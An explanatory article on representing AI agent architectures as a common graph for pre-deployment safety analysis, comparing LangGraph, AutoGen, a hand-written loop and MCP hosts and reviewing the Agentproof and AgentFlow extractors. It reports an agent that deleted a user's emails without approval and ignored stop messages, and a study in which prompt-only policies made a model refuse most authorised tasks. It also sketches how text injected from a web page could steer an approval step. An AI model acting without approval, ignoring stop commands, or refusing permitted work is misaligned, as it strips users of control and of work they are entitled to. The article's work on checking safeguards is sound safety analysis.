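# Can one common graph faithfully describe different AI agent architectures for safety analysis?

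## What are agent architectures, and what does a common graph of them look like?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and sees the result of each before choosing the next. For example, the model might search the web, read the results and then decide whether to search again. A chatbot that only answers questions is not an agent in this sense. The most familiar pattern is called ReAct (reason and act), which *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) describes as a cycle of thought, action and observation. The model writes down what to do next and calls a tool, and the tool's output is added to the text from which the model produces its next thought.

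Most of these actions are tool calls. A tool is a function that a developer offers to the model with a name, a description and a list of parameters. The model outputs a request to call the tool, such as `web_search` with a certain query, and ordinary code around the model either runs the function or refuses the request.

Orchestration is the code or framework that decides which model call, tool or agent runs next and what information it receives. For one agent with two tools, this is little more than a loop. With several agents, it must also determine which agent runs first, whether two may run at once, and how one agent's output reaches another. Agents can exchange messages or use shared state, which is a variable, file or database that more than one of them reads or writes. Memory is state that lasts beyond a single step, such as the history of a conversation. It matters for safety because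 information that one step writes may later influence a different agent or tool call, as *AgentFlow* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) points out. At a human approval step, the run stops until a person agrees to continue. Del Rosario and colleagues recommend such a step before any critical or irreversible action, such as a financial transaction or an important email.

An agent system's architecture is the arrangement of these parts, which is distinct from the framework used to build it. Del Rosario and colleagues use three different frameworks to build the same architecture, in which a model writes a complete plan before any tool output arrives. The code looks different each time. This makes it appealing to describe the architecture separately from the code, usually as a graph.

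A typed graph is a set of nodes, with edges joining pairs of them, in which every node and edge has a label from a fixed list. *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses V for the set of nodes and a function κ: V → K to give each node its kind. The edges form a set E ⊆ V × V × Δ, where each edge is a triple of source, target and edge kind. The lists K and Δ and any further attributes make up the schema. A common graph is one whose schema does not depend on the framework the developer used.

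People in this field use the word "graph" for several objects, and *MyAG* (Zhang, 2026) distinguishes three of them. A component graph records which agents and tools exist and which can reach which. A workflow graph records the order of execution, including branches and stopping conditions. A search graph records the states that a run passed through. Zhang compares them to a program's variable declarations, its logic and its runtime state. The common graphs that safety analysts draw before deployment combine the first two and usually add data flow.

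### Four builds of one system

Consider, as an example, a system with two agents. A reader agent searches the web and writes what it finds to a shared notes store. A sender agent reads the notes and sends email after a person approves. This system closely resembles one that Wang and colleagues use, and it is a good test case because it takes in text written by strangers and can take an action that nobody can undo.

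LangGraph, a framework from the company LangChain, is the easiest case because the developer writes the graph explicitly. LangChain's *Graph API* describes a LangGraph program as a shared state, nodes, which are functions that read the state and return updates to it, and edges, which determine which node runs next. An edge can be fixed or conditional. For a conditional edge, a routing function reads the state and returns the name of the next node. The state has named slots called channels. By default, a new value overwrites the old one, but the developer can attach a merge rule, called a reducer, which might instead append the new value to a list.

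For the running example, the developer declares a `notes` channel with an appending reducer and four nodes: `reader`, `sender` (which only drafts the email), `approve` and `send`. Fixed edges lead from `reader` to `sender` to `approve`. The `approve` node calls `interrupt()`, which pauses the run. The call returns the person's answer, and a conditional edge then leads to `send` or to the end. All the web searches happen inside the `reader` function, so the declared graph has one node for them, however many the model makes.

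AutoGen, which began at Microsoft Research, treats a multi-agent system as a conversation. In its round-robin group chat, the agents take turns and every message goes to all participants. The running example becomes a team of the reader, the sender, and a `UserProxyAgent` that stands in for the person. After the sender posts a draft, the proxy blocks the team until the person replies. On its next turn, the sender finds the reply in the conversation and calls `send_email`. The notes store is a pair of functions that the developer gives the agents as tools, although both agents also receive the full conversation. Microsoft's *Human in the Loop* tutorial recommends this kind of approval only for quick decisions, such as a button click, because a team can't be saved or resumed while it waits.

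Microsoft's AutoGen is now in maintenance mode, according to the notice in its *AutoGen* repository. It will get no new features, the community manages it, and the notice directs new users to Microsoft Agent Framework. Microsoft (2026) announced that framework's release candidate in February as the successor to both AutoGen and Semantic Kernel, an older Microsoft toolkit. *Microsoft Ships Agent Framework 1.0* reports that version 1.0 has since been released.

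Agent Framework, AutoGen's successor, uses graph edges differently. In GraphFlow, AutoGen's experimental graph feature, edges determine who acts next, while messages still go to everyone. In Agent Framework's workflows, according to Microsoft's migration guide, typed messages travel along the edges, and a step starts when a message reaches it. Developers can still build systems as conversations between agents. Microsoft's *Group Chat* documentation describes a group chat in Agent Framework where an orchestrator picks the next speaker and all agents see the full history.

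A developer can also do without a framework. The whole system then fits into a loop:

```
def run(prompt, tools, task):
    history = [prompt, task]
    while True:
        reply = model(history, tools)
        if reply.tool is None:
            return reply.text
        if reply.tool == "send_email" and not person_agrees(reply.args):
            result = "refused"
        else:
            result = tools[reply.tool](**reply.args)
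        history += [reply, result]

run(READER, {"web_search": web_search, "write_notes": write_notes}, task)
run(SENDER, {"read_notes": read_notes, "send_email": send_email}, task)
```

This code declares no nodes or edges. The agents run in the order of the last two lines, the approval step is part of an `if` statement, and the notes store is whatever file or database the two notes functions open.

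The fourth build uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024 to connect AI applications with external systems (Granados, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, 2026). MCP standardises the messages between an application and the programs that supply it with tools. The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) defines three roles: host, client and server. The host is the AI application, which coordinates the model, keeps the full conversation and handles consent. It creates a client for each outside program, and each client talks to exactly one server. Servers supply the tools and have no access to the whole conversation or to one another. The two main requests are `tools/list` and `tools/call`, both defined in the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026). The first returns the names, descriptions and parameters of a server's current tools, which may change over time,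 and the second runs one of them.

In this build, the running example has three servers, for search, notes and email. The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* describes how an application merges the tools of all its servers into one registry that the model can use. A single model with that registry could do the entire job. The host has to run two conversations, each with its own share of the tools, to keep reader and sender apart. Approval is a confirmation prompt in the host. Under the specification, there "SHOULD" always be a human who can deny a tool call, which in technical standards means a recommendation, not a requirement.

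MCP specifies how tools attach to an application, while LangGraph, AutoGen and the loop determine how the application uses its model. MCP is therefore not an alternative to the other three, and the host in the fourth build could itself be a LangGraph program or the loop above. Wang and colleagues' example combines the two levels, with its email tool on an MCP server and OpenAI's agent toolkit handling the transfer from one agent to the other. MCP still belongs in the comparison because a list of connected servers may be the only description of a system that an analyst gets.

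### The common graph

A small schema is enough for the example. It has four node kinds (agent, tool, store, human) and two edge kinds. A control edge from one node to another means that the first can cause the second to run. A data edge means that information can pass from the first to the second. The six nodes are `reader` and `sender` (agents), `web_search` and `send_email` (tools), `notes` (a store) and `approval` (a human). There are ten edges:

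| From | To | Kind | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| reader | web_search | control | the reader may start a search |
| reader | web_search | data | the query |
| web_search | reader | data | the search results |
| reader | notes | data | the reader writes notes |
| reader | sender | control | the sender's turn follows the reader's |
| notes | sender | data | the sender reads notes |
| sender | approval | control | the sender asks to send |
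| approval | send_email | control | the person agrees |
| sender | send_email | data | recipient and text |
| send_email | sender | data | delivery result |

Every entry describes something that may happen in a run. Nobody can tell beforehand whether the model will search once, five times or not at all, so Wang and colleagues include every transfer that the program permits.

The choice of schema is partly a matter of taste. Wang and colleagues would add nodes for each agent's prompt and model. Chen and colleagues would add start and end nodes, and they record reads and writes of shared state as separate facts rather than edges. An analyst can draw such a graph by hand for a system this small. For larger systems, programs called extractors can produce the graph from code, configuration or logs. *Agentproof* (2026), for example, has extractors for four frameworks.

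### Why analysts want one graph

The main attraction of a common graph is that an analyst can write a check once and apply it without knowing which framework the developer chose. *Agentproof* gives two typical checks, which test whether a workflow can reach a destructive tool and whether human review must come between two sensitive actions. An analyst can quickly answer both kinds of question from the table above. Deleting `approval` leaves no control path into `send_email`, so according to the graph no email goes out without human review. The data edges form a path from `web_search` through `reader`, `notes` and `sender` to `send_email`, so a stranger's web page can influence what the email contains and who receives it.

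Chen and colleagues make the strongest claim for this approach. They argue that frameworks with very different interfaces "all construct the same underlying graph", so an analyser needs only one new front end for each new framework. Their motivating example is an incident in which a multi-agent loop ran up a $47,000 bill before anyone noticed. In their LangGraph reconstruction, two steps hand work back and forth with no way out, and LangGraph compiles the program without an error. The fault appears in the graph as a cycle with no exit, which an analyser can check for before the program runs.

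A common graph also lets researchers compare systems. Wang and colleagues ran one query over 5,399 open-source agent programs in five frameworks to find paths by which text from a prompt could reach a sensitive tool, and reported such paths in 238 of the programs. If each framework had its own analyser, it would be hard to tell whether a difference between two frameworks came from the programs or the analysers.

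Auditors need something somewhat different, an inventory like the software bill of materials, which is a standard list of the packages in a program. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (April 2026) proposed the concept of a version for agents that would also cover model weights, prompts and tool servers, but did not provide a working tool. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026) explains that a benchmark score cannot replace such an inventory because it measures behaviour on selected tasks, while a deployment team has to decide whether a specific agent, with specific tools, credentials and approvals, should get access to specific systems. The team can compare an inventory with last month's version, sign it and archive it.

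A plain list does not quite meet this need, because the risk often depends on what each agent can use. When Wang and colleagues ran several inventory tools on 100 projects, one listed 971 components but connected no agent to its tools. Their own graph-based inventory contained 1,008 such connections between components.

These are good reasons to want a common graph, but they don't establish that one exists. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, identifies the field's core gap as the lack of a standard representation that keeps both the content of an agent's plan and the architectural properties that formal analysis needs. Chen and colleagues' claim applies only to orchestration frameworks, where the developer defines a workflow that a program can then inspect, and Wang and colleagues likewise cover only programs that use agent frameworks. Neither covers the hand-written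 loop or the bare MCP host.

A developer sketching any of the four builds would probably draw these same six nodes and ten edges, but the four programs are not interchangeable. The graph is safe to rely on for a given property only if systems that share it never differ in that property, so we need to know which differences between the four builds it leaves out.

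## When is a graph faithful to the system it describes?

Let g be a schema, treated as a function from systems to graphs, so that g(x) is the graph a careful analyst would draw of system x. Let P be a yes-or-no property of systems, such as "no email goes out unless a person has agreed to it". The schema is faithful for P if, for all systems x and y under consideration,

g(x) = g(y) implies P(x) = P(y).

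In other words, if two systems have the same graph, either both have property P or neither does. P can be any yes-or-no question about a system, even one that requires comparing several runs, such as whether a password ever influences what the agent sends.

Equivalently, a schema is faithful if some rule h gives the right answer from the graph alone, so that P(x) = h(g(x)) for every system x. If all systems with the same graph have the same answer, h can assign that answer to the graph. If two systems share a graph but have different answers, h must be wrong about at least one of them. Database theorists use the same condition to decide whether views, which are stored extracts of a database, hold enough information to answer a query. *Synthesizing nested relational queries from implicit specifications* (2022) says that views determine a query if any two databases with the same views give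 the same answer to the query.

Whether a graph is faithful therefore depends on the question. The six-node graph in the running example is faithful for the question of whether the system has a tool that sends email, because the list of nodes shows the answer. It is not faithful for the question of whether a run costs less than ten dollars, because two developers can connect the same six nodes but use models with very different prices.

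Faithfulness is also relative to a range of systems. Suppose a company builds all its agents on an in-house framework that blocks every email until a person approves it. A schema with no place to record the blocking loses nothing among those agents, because they all do it. The same schema can lose information when it also has to cover other frameworks, which may not block emails. A common graph is meant to cover many frameworks, so it is harder to make faithful than a framework's own graph. Adding a node type or an attribute can never make a schema less faithful, because systems that have the same detailed graph also have the same simpler one. But it does make more work for the extractor, which has to find the added detail in the code.

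### Two systems with one graph

Suppose system x is safe, system y is unsafe, and both have the graph G. An analysis that uses only the graph returns the same verdict for both, so "safe" would be wrong about y and "unsafe" would be wrong about x. It could return "unknown", but that would leave the safety of both systems undetermined.

Randomizing the answer doesn't help. If the analysis answers "safe" with probability p and "unsafe" otherwise, it is right about x with probability p and about y with probability 1 − p, so its average accuracy over the two is one half. A cleverer algorithm, or a language model that reads the graph, doesn't help either, because the input doesn't contain the fact that separates x from y.

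The four builds already include something close to such a pair. In the LangGraph build, code enforces approval by checking the person's answer, and nothing the sender's model writes can change the result. In the AutoGen build, the sender's model reads the answer and decides whether to call `send_email`, a tool it has had from the start. The developer can write a prompt asking the model to wait for approval, but no code checks the call against the person's answer.

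A developer might well draw the same graph for both. The check from the previous section, which deletes `approval` and looks for a remaining control path into `send_email`, would then pass both.

I think this drawing of the AutoGen build is wrong. The sender can call `send_email` directly, but the table of ten edges has no control edge for that call. With that edge added, the two graphs would differ.

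In the LangGraph build, the routing function after `approve` reads the stored answer. Suppose a second version changes only that function, so that it passes the conversation to a model, instructs the model to choose `send` only if the person agreed, and follows the model's choice. The next step can still be either `send` or the end, so both versions have the same nodes and edges, all of them correct. But the second version can send an email that nobody approved if the model misreads "fine, but wait until Monday" or obeys a sentence the reader copied from a web page.

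The difference would show in the table column that explains the edge from `approval` to `send_email` as "the person agrees", but that column is a comment for human readers and not part of the schema. To distinguish the two versions, the schema would need a node or an attribute for policies that code enforces. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026) partly addresses this with an edge type called `may_guard`, which records that a safeguard is visible in the code but not that it works.

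### How much the difference matters in practice

Vendors already tell developers not to confuse the two kinds of approval. In the documentation for its coding agent Claude Code, Anthropic describes written instruction files as "context, not enforced configuration". It tells developers to use a hook, a shell command that runs at a fixed point in the agent's cycle, if they want to block an action regardless of what the model decides.

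Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) measured the gap in *Designing for Doubt* by running seven models as tool-calling agents in 144 simulated scenarios from personnel work and server administration. In 120 of them, the agent lacked an input, a confirmed fact or an authorisation, and should have stopped. In the other 24, the user had supplied everything the agent needed, and it should have gone ahead. With the policy only in the system prompt, agents stopped in 63% to 83% of the hazardous scenarios, depending on the model. With a wrapper that checked the conditions before each tool call, they stopped in 87.5% to 91%. The prompt also made some models far too cautious. GPT-4o completed 4% of the authorised tasks with the prompt and 92% with the wrapper.

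Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian attribute the wrapper's shortfall from 100% to runs where the agent declined by itself and never called a tool, rather than to dangerous calls getting past the wrapper. But the wrapper asks a second model whether the user has authorised the action, so even this enforcement rests partly on a model's judgement. Newer models may also follow the prompt more reliably than these seven did, which would narrow the gap. A lower failure rate still wouldn't establish the property in question, that *no* unapproved email goes out.

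Telling an agent to wait for approval has also failed outside simulations. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, told the AI agent OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she said so. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, this had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software shortens the earlier conversation to make room, and her instruction was lost. The agent started deleting emails, and a screenshot described on Simon Willison's weblog shows that it continued through several messages telling it to stop. None of this required a change in the connections between components, so a graph of those connections would look the same before and after the compaction.

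### A correct extractor is not enough

It is tempting to blame the extractor when two different systems get the same graph. *Agentproof* contains a precise definition of what an extractor has to get right. Let W be the workflow object, the data structure that a framework such as LangGraph builds from the developer's code. The extractor is correct for W if its graph meets three conditions:

- Every node corresponds to a computation step in W (no phantom nodes).
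- Every computation step in W appears as a node (no missing nodes).
- There is an edge from u to v if and only if W permits a transition from the step for u to the step for v.

Both LangGraph versions of the email system have the same steps and permit the same transitions, so a correct extractor must return the same connections for both. *Agentproof*'s schema has eight node kinds (entry, exit, tool, LLM, router, human, subgraph and passthrough) and four edge kinds (direct, conditional, parallel and loop), but none of them records whether code enforces the person's answer. *Agentproof*'s strictest approval check applies the same deletion test to all human nodes at once. If the nodes are labeled correctly, both versions pass, though only one guarantees approval. The schema is therefore unfaithful for this property, even though the extractor satisfies the definition.

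The definition also leaves out node kinds. By default, *Agentproof* identifies a human step in LangGraph by the word "human" in its name and treats human steps without that word as model calls. It would presumably classify the example's `approve` node as a model call and report that no human gate exists, even though the graph contains every node and edge. If the developer renamed the node `human_approve`, the tool would no longer report a missing gate. It might also classify a model step called `humanize_text` as a human step.

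The definition is also limited because it compares the graph with the workflow object, not the whole program. The web searches inside the LangGraph build's `reader` function belong to a single step in W, so an extractor can omit all of them and still be correct. *Agentproof*'s own accuracy test is even narrower. The extractors found all nodes and edges in 27 test cases, but these used stubs, simplified stand-ins for real framework objects.

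### Soundness, precision and over-approximation

An analyst with an unfaithful schema can still choose which kind of error to make. The theory behind this choice is abstract interpretation, which Patrick Cousot and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977. The analyst replaces a program's actual behaviour with a simpler description and proves things about that description. *Abstract Interpretation* calls an abstraction sound if no conclusion drawn from it is wrong about the real program, and complete if it leaves out nothing relevant to the question. Unsound analyses miss real faults, and incomplete ones raise false alarms. The fewer false alarms an analysis raises, the more precise it is.

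The usual way to get soundness is over-approximation, which means describing everything the system might do and probably some things it can't. If none of the described behaviours is harmful, then no real behaviour is harmful either, because the description includes them all.

A system with 5 agents and 8 tools has 5 × 8 = 40 possible edges from an agent to a tool. Suppose that 9 of them are real, meaning the agent can actually call the tool. A graph with all 40 edges is sound because it can't miss a dangerous connection, but it is only 9/40 = 22.5% precise, and the other 31 edges can cause false alarms. A graph with 12 edges that include the 9 real ones is also sound and is 75% precise. A graph with 8 edges, all real, is 100% precise but unsound because it omits a real edge. If that edge leads to `send_email`, an analyst may declare an unsafe system safe.

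For any schema, the most precise sound analysis answers "safe" only when every system with the given graph is safe. In the approval example, some systems with that graph only request approval without enforcing it, so the analysis must treat all approval nodes as absent. It never misses an unapproved email, but it also raises a false alarm for every system that does enforce approval. An analysis based on an unfaithful schema can therefore be sound, but it can't also be free of false alarms.

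Extra edges that over-approximate what the system might do don't make a graph unsound, but extra safeguards do, because they make the system look more restricted than it is. An extractor can easily add a safeguard that doesn't exist, for example by reading "ask before sending" in a prompt and drawing an approval gate.

The direction also depends on the property being checked. Cousot notes that a model can be correct for safety properties, which require that something bad never happens, but wrong for liveness properties, which require that something good eventually does. In Chen and colleagues' $47,000 loop, for example, a single spurious edge from the cycle to the end node would hide the fault. A graph with all possible edges would include that edge and so miss the bug, even though it looks like the cautious choice.

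When *Agentproof* checks rules about the order of steps, it follows every path in the graph, including paths that a model or a routing condition would never select. This over-approximation is sound relative to the graph, but its developers haven't measured how many false alarms it produces in practice.

### The two extremes

At one extreme, the graph connects every component to every other. For a given set of components, this graph is the same however the developer wired them, so it is faithful only for properties that don't depend on the wiring. Every check for a forbidden connection fails on it, even if the system has no such connection.

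The other extreme is the full code together with the model's weights. If this counts as a graph, it is faithful for every property of the program, because two systems that share all their code and weights are the same program. But faithfulness only guarantees that the description determines whether a property holds, and this may still be hard to work out. Database theorists make the same distinction. *Datalog Rewritings of Regular Path Queries using Views* (2015) points out that views can determine the answer to a query even when no query in a particular language can compute that answer from them.

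For agents, the second question can be impossible to answer. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) considers an agent that runs a harmless program p and, if p ever finishes, runs a dangerous program q. The agent is unsafe exactly when p finishes. No algorithm can decide in general whether a program finishes, so none can decide in general whether an agent is safe, even with a complete description of the agent.

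Real agents have limited context windows, limited value sizes and timeouts. Franco and Gershenson prove that under such limits the problem becomes decidable, provided that one can also decide which programs count as dangerous. The agent must eventually stop or return to an earlier state, so simulating it settles the question. But the problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve using memory polynomial in the size of the input. It remains this hard even when one can read the agent's description.

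Testing does no better in the worst case. Suppose the context holds L entries, each a whole number from 0 to B, and a verifier can only observe what the agent does in contexts the verifier chooses. Franco and Gershenson show that if the verifier observes fewer than (B + 1)^L + L − 1 contexts, there are always two agents, one safe and one unsafe, that get the same verdict. The proof repeats the shared-graph argument with a list of test results in place of the graph. With ten possible values and twenty entries, the verifier would need more than 10^20 observations.

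These worst-case results are about agents designed to be hard to check, so some useful questions about ordinary agents may still be answerable. In the LangGraph build with the original routing function, a programmer can confirm the approval rule by reading a few lines, as long as no other code can send email. A good schema would keep facts like this and omit most others.

### Soundiness, and what it would mean for agents

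Most practical program analysers are not fully sound, even for ordinary software. *In Defense of Soundiness* (Livshits et al., 2015) introduced the word "soundy" for analyses that over-approximate most language features but deliberately ignore a few that experts know to be difficult. The standard example is JavaScript's `eval`, which runs text as code. A sound analyser would have to assume that the text could do anything, which would make its results too imprecise to use. Many analysers instead assume that `eval` does nothing unless they can work out the text in advance.

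Livshits and colleagues accept this as reasonable engineering but want tool builders to state clearly which features their tools ignore. Eleven years later, they often still don't. Rafieian, Hicks and Wei (2026), in *Agentic Root Cause Reasoning and Localization of Unsoundness*, compared the call graphs from three Java analysers with the calls made when the programs ran, and found 1,459 calls missing from the graphs. Their system traces such gaps to particular places in the analyser's code and inserts warnings there. On programs it had not seen, the warnings flagged 74% to 92% of the unsoundness. This is encouraging for agent graphs, since a warning about the program at hand is more useful than a general disclaimer, although nobody should expect the same percentages for agents.

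A list of exceptions for agent graphs might begin like this:

| Feature the analysis ignores | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Plugins, remote MCP tools and functions registered during a run | Edges to some tools are missing |
| Agents or transitions added during a run | The checked graph is out of date |
| Permissions of the account the program runs under | The graph has the tool but not what the tool can reach |
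| Conditions inside routing functions | Enforced and requested approval look the same |
| Tools that run code written by the model | One node stands for any program at all |

Cui discusses the hidden tools and the missing permissions, and *Agentproof* covers changes to the graph during a run. The last row is the agent counterpart of `eval`. Franco and Gershenson show that a list of approved tools gives little protection if one of them is a general interpreter, because the danger moves from the agent's choice of tool to the data it passes to the interpreter.

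Livshits and colleagues also warn that "sound except for X" gives the reader very little information if X occurs in almost every real program. Several rows of the table come close to this for agents. Code execution is the worst of them, since a coding agent can hardly work without it. An analyst could not reasonably list the model's own choices as an exception, because the analysis would then ignore the agent. It has to assume that the model may make any choice the surrounding code permits.

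## How do current tools turn different frameworks into one graph?

An extractor can load a program and inspect the workflow object that the framework builds, as *Agentproof* (March 2026) mainly does. It can also read the source code without running anything, as AgentFlow (Wang and colleagues, July 2026) does. Inspecting the workflow object is easier because Python has already looked up every variable and import, but this method misses anything the framework doesn't store. Reading the source code gives the extractor everything the developer wrote, but the extractor then has to work out how the framework will interpret that code.

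### Agentproof: graphs from workflow objects

Every node in an *Agentproof* graph has exactly one of eight kinds, including router (a step that picks a branch) and subgraph (a group of agents). A function T gives each node a set of tool names, which must be empty unless the node is a tool node. The edges form a set E ⊆ V × V, so two nodes can have at most one edge in each direction. None of the four edge kinds represents data.

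The tool supports LangGraph, AutoGen, CrewAI (which organises agents into crews that work through a list of tasks) and Google's Agent Development Kit, or ADK (which nests agents inside one another). Each has its own extractor:

| Framework | What becomes a node | What becomes an edge |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | each declared step | each declared transition, fixed or conditional |
| CrewAI | each task | the order of the tasks or the manager's routing, plus context dependencies between tasks |
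| AutoGen | each agent that can speak | each permitted change of speaker |
| Google ADK | each agent and each group of agents | the order in a sequence, the branches of a parallel group, the way back in a loop |

LangGraph has its own start and end markers. For frameworks without them, the extractor adds artificial ones. For AutoGen, it also adds an edge from every speaker that has no successor to the artificial end marker.

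The meaning of an edge varies slightly across the four cases. A LangGraph edge means that one step may run after another, while a context dependency in CrewAI means that one task needs another's output. An AutoGen edge shows who may speak next, although in a group chat every participant receives the message. The schema has no separate labels for these meanings, so an analyst has to know which framework an edge came from to tell what it implies about information flow.

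The AutoGen build of the email system shows how much the result of a check can depend on the mapping. The reader, the sender and the person's proxy take turns, so the extractor would give each a node and connect the three in a ring. None of them speaks last, so no edge leads to the invented exit, and the checks would report that the run can never end. AutoGen developers can attach a stopping condition to a team, such as a maximum number of messages, but this schema cannot represent one. One of *Agentproof*'s test workflows, a round-robin brainstorming team, fails because its exit is unreachable. That team may well loop endlessly, but a team with a stopping condition would have the same graph under the published mapping.

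The sender causes a different problem because it is a model that also holds the `send_email` tool, and a node can have only one kind. If the extractor labels the sender as a model call, the graph has no email tool and T is empty. The deletion test for unapproved emails then passes only because there is no email tool to reach. If the extractor labels it as a tool node, the test finds a path that avoids the person and correctly raises an alarm.

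Once it has a graph, *Agentproof* runs six checks:

- Every exit can be reached from the entry.
- Every node that a run can reach has a path to some exit.
- Every node other than an exit has an outgoing edge.
- Every edge that leaves a router is conditional.
- The graph contains at least one human node.
- Every tool node names its tools.

These are standard graph searches, and they take about a tenth of a second on a graph of 5,000 nodes. When a search finds a defect, the tool prints a path that leads to it. In the motivating example, a developer adds a step that drafts replies to normal-priority emails but forgets to connect it to the step that sends the replies. The printed path runs from the start through the classifier and the router to the drafting step, where the run gets stuck. A test would find this defect only if it included a normal-priority email.

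Users can also write rules about the order of events, such as `tool:draft_email -> F tool:human_review`, which is meant to require a review after every draft. The tool turns each rule into a finite automaton, a small machine whose state changes with each event, and searches all reachable pairs of graph node and automaton state for a violation. However, the automaton for this kind of rule detects a violation only when a second draft arrives before a review, so a workflow that drafts one email and stops without a review would pass. The rule language also has no direct way to require that one event come before another. The sample rule for deployments, `tool:deploy -> F tool:approve`, requires approval after the deployment. For the email system, the deletion test is therefore much closer to what an analyst wants than any of these rules.

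The developers tested the tool on 18 small workflows that they wrote themselves and seeded with common mistakes. Five had structural defects: two dead ends, one unreachable exit, one router with the wrong kind of edge and one tool node without tools. Ten had no human node. The developers report a precision of 0.75 for the human-node check, with one false positive, but this excludes cases they considered arguable. These figures imply that three of the ten workflows were clear violations, one was a false alarm and six were arguable. The developers acknowledge that the results show the tool can find planted faults, but don't measure how common such faults are in real systems.

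The evidence on extraction is limited, despite perfect scores on 27 test cases (five for LangGraph, seven each for CrewAI and AutoGen, and eight for ADK). The developers compared each extracted graph with a hand-made one, and the extractors also labeled the node kinds correctly for entries, exits, tools and AutoGen agents. But the same team wrote the test stubs, so the results mainly show that the extractors handle the patterns their developers had in mind.

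*Agentproof* describes three better ways to find LangGraph's human steps than guessing from their names: checking the `interrupt_before` and `interrupt_after` settings, scanning each function for calls that wait for input, and asking users to label the steps. Agentproof's developers plan to add the settings check next. That check would still miss the `approve` node in the email example, which pauses the run by calling `interrupt()` inside its own function. Scanning the function could catch that call, but the developers expect scanning to produce false positives.

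### AgentFlow: graphs from source code

AgentFlow starts with a registry of the classes, functions, decorators and arguments that have a special meaning in a framework. Wang and colleagues illustrate the process with their own version of the email system, which uses OpenAI's Agents SDK and names the sender `OpsAgent`.

The analyser first recognises that `Agent(...)` creates an agent and that `HostedMCPTool(...)` creates a tool on an MCP server. The agent's definition contains `tools=[send_email]`, where `send_email` is only a variable name, so the analyser traces the variable to its definition, which contains the server's address and the setting `require_approval="always"`. It then records facts, including `Call(OpsAgent, SendEmail)` and `BranchIf(ApprovalPolicy, SendEmail)`. Finally, it assembles these facts into a graph, adding the connections inside each agent first and then those between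 agents.

The result is an Agent Dependency Graph, which has three layers over one set of nodes. The nodes are agents, prompts, models, capabilities, memory states and control policies. "Capability" here means a tool, an MCP server or a packaged skill that an agent can call.

- The component layer records what belongs to what, such as which prompt, model and tools an agent has. Its edges have no direction.
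- The control-flow layer records which agent may call a tool or hand over to another agent. If a policy g guards the step from agent a to target t, the graph contains a → g → t instead of a → t.
- The data-flow layer has six types of edge: from prompts to agents, from agents to tools (arguments) and back (results), from agent to agent (messages), and from agents to memory and back (writes and reads).

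This schema can express more than *Agentproof*'s. It represents an approval setting as a policy node and an instruction to ask for approval as part of a prompt node, so the graph can distinguish enforced approval from requested approval. This works when approval is a framework setting, as it is here. But the two LangGraph versions of the email system differ only inside a routing function, which may contain no framework construct to recognise.

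If the notes store is a memory object that the framework provides, AgentFlow can draw the path from the reader through the store to the sender. But if two ordinary tool functions open the same file, the connection is in the tools' code, which Wang and colleagues leave to conventional program analysis. An analyst would have to run that analysis separately and combine the results with the graph.

In total, the registry contains 143 constructs from five frameworks. AutoGen isn't one of them. The table shows how many constructs affect control flow and data flow (one construct can do both), next to the results of the search for risky programs:

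| Framework | Constructs | Control flow | Data flow | Projects | Projects flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain/LangGraph | 27 | 22 | 3 | 3,823 | 133 (3.5%) |
| CrewAI | 15 | 8 | 4 | 947 | 10 (1.1%) |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | 48 | 23 | 12 | 442 | 63 (14.3%) |
| LlamaIndex | 22 | 6 | 7 | 146 | 27 (18.5%) |
| Semantic Kernel | 31 | 2 | 6 | 41 | 5 (12.2%) |

Only 3 of the 27 LangGraph constructs carry any data-flow meaning. Those three might cover most of the data flow, because LangGraph passes most information through one shared state. But steps usually update that state by returning an ordinary Python dictionary, which a registry of special constructs can easily miss. LangChain and LangGraph projects make up 71% of the programs Wang and colleagues studied, so any gap here affects most of their results.

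The last column shows why comparing frameworks is hard even with a common graph. AgentFlow flagged LlamaIndex projects about 17 times as often as CrewAI projects. People may build riskier things with LlamaIndex, or the CrewAI front end may recover fewer of the relevant edges. All five frameworks share one query, but each has its own extraction rules, so it is still hard to separate differences between the programs from differences between the analysers, which are now in the front ends.

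The registry also goes out of date as vendors replace their frameworks. Microsoft has moved on to Agent Framework, so new projects have little reason to choose AutoGen, which *Agentproof* has an extractor for, or Semantic Kernel, which AgentFlow has rules for.

### Is a larger graph a better one?

Wang and colleagues compared AgentFlow with two older open-source tools. Repello's *Agent Wiz* has a separate parser for each of ten frameworks, including AutoGen, and extracts agents, tools and the transitions between them. It writes the graph and the framework's name to a file, which a second command turns into a report on possible threats. *Agentic Radar* handles five frameworks and produces a report with a picture of the workflow, a list of tools and MCP servers, and a table of known vulnerabilities in those tools. Both tools rely on the syntax of the code and, unlike AgentFlow, don't trace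 variables.

The test set had 60 projects, 20 each from LangGraph, CrewAI and the OpenAI Agents SDK:

| | Agent Wiz | Agentic Radar | AgentFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects analysed successfully | 60 | 31 | 59 |
| Median nodes per project | 4 | 2.5 | 17 |
| Median edges per project | none | 2 | 28 |
| Control edges in total | 185 | 352 | 639 |
| Data edges in total | none | none | 1,222 |

AgentFlow recovers more than the older tools, partly because its schema includes data flow, which they don't record. Data edges make up 43% of AgentFlow's edges. *Agentic Radar* and AgentFlow each found about 11 control-flow edges per project they managed to analyse, though this comparison is rough because the 31 projects may have been unusual.

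*Agentic Radar*'s median of 2.5 nodes is also puzzling, because the median node count for the 31 projects where it worked has to be a whole number. Wang and colleagues presumably counted the 29 failures as empty graphs. If so, the median largely reflects how often the tool failed. When it worked, it found an average of almost nine nodes per project.

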